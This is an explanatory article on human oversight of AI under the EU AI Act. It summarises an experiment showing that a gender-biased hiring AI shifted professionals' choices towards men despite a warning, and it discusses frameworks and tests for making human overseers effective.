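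The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants for jobs and loans. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and their score stood for performance at work. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" kind predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

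In the summer of 2023, the professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired did more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants could also see how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

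| Help | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Towards women | Towards Germans |
| Fair AI | None found | Towards Germans |
| Generic AI | Towards men | Towards Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This small influence still turned a preference for women into a preference for men, despite the warning.

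Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That explains why they ignored so much of the advice and earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. It doesn't mean they were good overseers. They probably made the generic AI's discrimination milder than if the AI had decided alone, but they did so by disregarding advice in general, and they disregarded the fair AI just as much.

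The experiment made oversight hard by giving participants a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which was more accurate on the researchers' data (91% against 85% for hiring). Nobody had told them that their job was to prevent discrimination. Real recruiters can face the same conflict, but an employer that paid them for fair decisions might get a different result. Because the researchers didn't train anyone in oversight, the results don't show what a good course could add. They are evidence against relying on experience and a warning, since the participants had relevant professional experience and 55% often used decision-support software.

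In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they decide. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and said that without feedback they could not tell whether their decisions had been right. Article 26 gives the overseer authority, but a recruiter who believes the company wants a certain kind of candidate may never use that authority.

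### Proposals for better oversight

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends replacing reliance on individual overseers with a system that checks both the AI and the people using it. Employers would give staff clear rules for overruling the AI, show them data on their own decisions and monitor the combined results of staff and AI for bias. These proposals match what participants asked for, but the experiment did not test them.

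*Better together* argues that oversight is for accountability and empathy as well as for correcting biased output. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person rarely catches an error. This is a good reason to keep someone responsible, but it doesn't show that the decisions are sound.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to set out what an overseer needs. It has three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to overrule it. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

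Even the lowest level of oversight can be impossible. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late to react, however well trained the driver was.

According to the framework, an overseer needs five things to detect errors and act on them. The right-hand column applies them to a head of HR who supervises software that ranks applicants.

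| Condition | What it would take |
|---|---|
| The information exists and arrives in time | Applications and pass rates for each position, before rejections go out |
| The overseer can notice the relevant signs | A display that highlights unusual rankings, and time to look at them |
| The overseer can interpret them | Knowledge of the job, clear standards and feedback on past hires |
| The overseer is able to act | Permission to change a ranking, and willingness to do it |
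| The action is practical | Enough recruiters to reread rejected applications |

Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but these are only part of what they need. A fully qualified head of HR would still be a poor overseer if she had 15 seconds for each application. The Act also requires that overseers get "necessary support", which could cover the rest if regulators read it to include time, staff and feedback. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

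They tried their template for planning oversight on four cases, including hiring, where they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know before a tool goes live, but this was an exercise on paper and did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. The framework also leaves hard problems unsolved, such as how people can supervise several interacting AI systems.

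Testing would address the law's weakest assumption more directly, because an overseer can satisfy every description in Article 26 on paper and still miss most of a tool's mistakes. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter also writes that the draft did not consider human error in supervision, which is too strong, since the Act does address automation bias.

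An authority checking whether an overseer is competent could ask the employer for the overseer's results on a test using past cases with known errors. For a hiring tool, the employer could also have the overseer decide on some applicants before seeing the AI's suggestion, which Green lists among the more promising ways to improve decisions. The Act doesn't require such a test, but the standards on human oversight are still unfinished, and their drafters could include one.
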